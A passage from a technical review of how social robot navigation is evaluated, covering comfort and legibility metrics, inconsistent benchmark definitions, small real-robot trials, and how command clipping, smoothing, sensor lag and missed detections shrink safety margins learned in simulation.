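If a robot and a person approach each other head-on and pass 1 m apart, the robot may have moved over by 0.9 m and the person by 0.1 m, or the person may have done nearly all of the avoiding. The closest distance is 1 m in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to estimate how far the robot and the person each left their intended route, as *SACSoN* does for people.

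Jafari and colleagues tuned their two controllers in simulation by looking for the settings with the highest sum of the comfort metric and a speed metric. A robot that drove straight ahead at full speed and relied on the pedestrian to avoid it could get the highest total, so they had to require a minimum score on each metric.

Distance also doesn't measure whether people can tell what the robot is about to do. In one of the hallway passes, the distance-based robot detected a pedestrian but took about a second to start steering, and then moved to its left. The pedestrian, who had seen no reaction until then, moved to the same side at about the same time. The robot slowed down and swerved back to the right to avoid a collision. An earlier move to one side, even a small one, would probably have shown the pedestrian where to go. The usual measures would record this pass as a success with a somewhat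 small clearance, but a researcher could count how often the robot and the pedestrian move to the same side, or how often people change direction twice.

The robot can also delay other people. If it saves 3 s by pushing through a stream of ten walkers, and each of them loses half a second, the walkers lose 5 s in total. The robot's navigation time reflects the 3 s saved, but none of the seven CrowdNav measures includes the walkers' delay. This delay is easy to measure in a simulator by running the same crowd without the robot and comparing people's arrival times.

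None of these three effects can appear when the simulated people ignore the robot, as they do in the usual CrowdNav test. A study of courtesy therefore also needs people who react to the robot, and its results are only as realistic as those reactions.

### How unevenly researchers measure these things

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues propose common standards for evaluation in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation* (2025). They define a socially navigating robot by eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and responsiveness to context. They also describe a metrics framework for comparing results from different simulators, robots and datasets.

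The CrowdNav measures cover safety directly, but comfort and politeness only through distance. They do not cover legibility or whether a robot adapts to its context, for instance by driving differently in a hospital corridor than in a station hall. A policy can therefore score best on all seven measures and remain untested on most of what Francis and colleagues ask for.

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) concludes that the field still has no agreed way to compare methods, and warns that this can lead to contradictory conclusions. Its search of one database, IEEE Xplore, found 130 papers from January 2020 to July 2025, and 85 of them met the criteria for analysis.

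Two studies in this section report "space compliance" but define it differently, so their figures can't show which robot was more considerate. Jafari and colleagues report 11 per cent for their time-based robot. This is the share of the robot's path within 1.2 m of a person, so lower is better. Vaglio and colleagues report 83.5 per cent for theirs, which is the share of time steps spent more than 0.5 m from everybody, so higher is better.

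Studies measure even closest distance differently. Vaglio and colleagues measure it from the edge of the robot to the edge of a person's shoe, while others measure between body outlines or between centres. Jafari and colleagues compare their robots' closest distances with figures from other groups' papers, some of them from simulations, and find that their robots kept farther away than a learned policy and two versions of ORCA. They acknowledge that the experiments had no common set-up, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

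### Trials on real robots

Gong and colleagues tested their human-following policy on a small robot whose wheels let it move sideways, as in the simulator. The robot completed 7 of 10 runs among moving pedestrians and fixed obstacles. They attribute the three failures to missed detections of moving obstacles, inaccurate estimates of where fixed boundaries lay, and a target who walked faster than the robot could drive.

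With only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. That range includes the policy's 78 per cent success rate in simulation, so this trial can't show whether the policy does worse on a real robot.

Gong and colleagues write that the policy itself remained robust in every run. Separating the policy from the rest of the system helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it judges the policy too favorably. A good policy should cope with some missed detections, and the whole system affects the people around the robot. The policy is not at fault for losing the fast target, because no policy can make a robot exceed its top speed. At the simulated robot's limit of 1.2 m/s, a target who walks away at 1.4 m/s gets from 1 m to 5 m ahead in 20 s, and at 5 m the robot has lost them.

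Reports of other trials of learned policies give even less information. Yao and colleagues describe their SoNIC trials through selected cases, such as the person who circled the robot. These cases show that the system can work, but not how often. Vaglio and colleagues tested their policy on a TurtleBot 4, a small indoor robot, with five or six people walking around it. They report success in several experiments without saying how many they ran or how many failed.

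In the much larger hallway experiment by Jafari and colleagues, both autonomous controllers passed the person safely every time, in 320 passes altogether. That result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1 per cent, and neither controller was a learned policy. The experiment also shows that success rate is a poor measure of comfort, since people gave the distance-based robot only 2.97 out of 5 despite its perfect safety record.

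Simulation had also predicted the robots' behaviour poorly, even with a single pedestrian. Jafari and colleagues tuned both controllers in a simulator, where they behaved similarly. The distance-based controller had a shortest time to collision of 1.1 s and an average speed near the pedestrian of about 1.28 m/s, compared with 1.2 s and about 1.15 m/s for the time-based one. In the hallway, the distance-based robot passed at 1.85 m/s and its shortest time to collision fell to 0.58 s, while the time-based robot slowed to 0.72 m/s. A designer with only the simulated results would have expected people to feel much the same about both.

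### How a margin learned in simulation can disappear

Gong and colleagues clipped and smoothed the policy's commands before sending them to the motors, as designers often do to protect the hardware and avoid jerky movement. But the policy had learned how much clearance to keep in a simulator where the robot carried out every command exactly and immediately, and Gong and colleagues don't report how much clearance the robot lost because of the clipping and smoothing.

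Clipping reduces a command to what the robot can do. If the policy outputs a sideways velocity of 1 m/s to avoid someone and the robot can reach only 0.5 m/s, after half a second the robot has moved 0.25 m less than commanded. That shortfall equals the fixed margin around people in SoNIC. Clipping can also change the direction of travel. If each component has a limit of 0.5 m/s, a command of 1 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s to the side becomes 0.5 m/s in both directions, which turns the robot's path from 27° to 45° off straight ahead. Many delivery robots can't move sideways at all, so they lose that part of the command.

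Smoothing delays every change. A common filter mixes the new command $a_t$ with the previous output $u_{t-1}$:

$$u_t=\beta u_{t-1}+(1-\beta)a_t.$$

When the policy commands a stop, a robot moving at speed $v$ drives on for a further

$$v\,\Delta t\,(\beta+\beta^2+\dots)=v\,\Delta t\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

At 1 m/s, with steps of 0.25 s and β = 0.5, this is another 0.25 m. Training the policy with the filter in the simulator would teach it to brake earlier. This would be better than removing the filter, since the hallway ratings suggest that people dislike jerky movement.

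Slow sensing has a similar effect. The laser scanner in the SoNIC trials produced about six scans per second, so the latest scan could be up to a sixth of a second old. If the robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone who is approaching at 1.5 m/s, the gap can shrink by 0.42 m between scans. A good forecast makes up for this if the person keeps walking straight, but not if they have just turned into the robot's path.

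A missed detection removes the margin. Gong and colleagues' network sets the entry for an undetected person to zero, so the policy can't distinguish that person from empty floor. If the detector misses the approaching person for half a second, the robot and that person get 1.25 m closer before the robot can react. Adaptive margins don't help, because the robot can keep them only around people it is tracking. Detectors often miss someone in a crowd. If a detector finds each of 20 people in 95 per cent of scans and the misses are independent, only 36 per cent of scans include everybody.

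Sensors can also detect a person but get their shape wrong. The laser on many robots is 10 to 20 cm above the floor, where it detects two legs but not the shoes below, which extend 20 to 30 cm forward from the ankle. A robot that stops 0.25 m from the nearest laser reading could already be touching someone's toes. In the hallway experiment, the robot misclassified the person beside it as a wall based on its laser readings, which affected how it drove just after passing.

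Vaglio and colleagues measured how much the shape of simulated people matters by training the same network in two ways. The simulated laser saw people as single discs in one version and as pairs of moving legs in the other. In tests with legs and shoes, the disc-trained policy had a success rate of 73.1 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent for the leg-trained policy. Episodes ended with the robot hitting an obstacle or driving into someone in front of it 24.5 per cent of the time with the disc-trained policy and 3.3 per cent with the leg-trained one. The disc-trained policy stopped for people in its way 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the leg-trained policy.

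These tests also ran in a simulator, so they show only how much one known mismatch worsens the results, not the whole difference between simulation and real use. To find out how much of a policy's margin remains on a real robot, researchers would have to measure the real distances with cameras fixed in the room, both with the command filter on and with it off, and compare them with the distances in the simulator.
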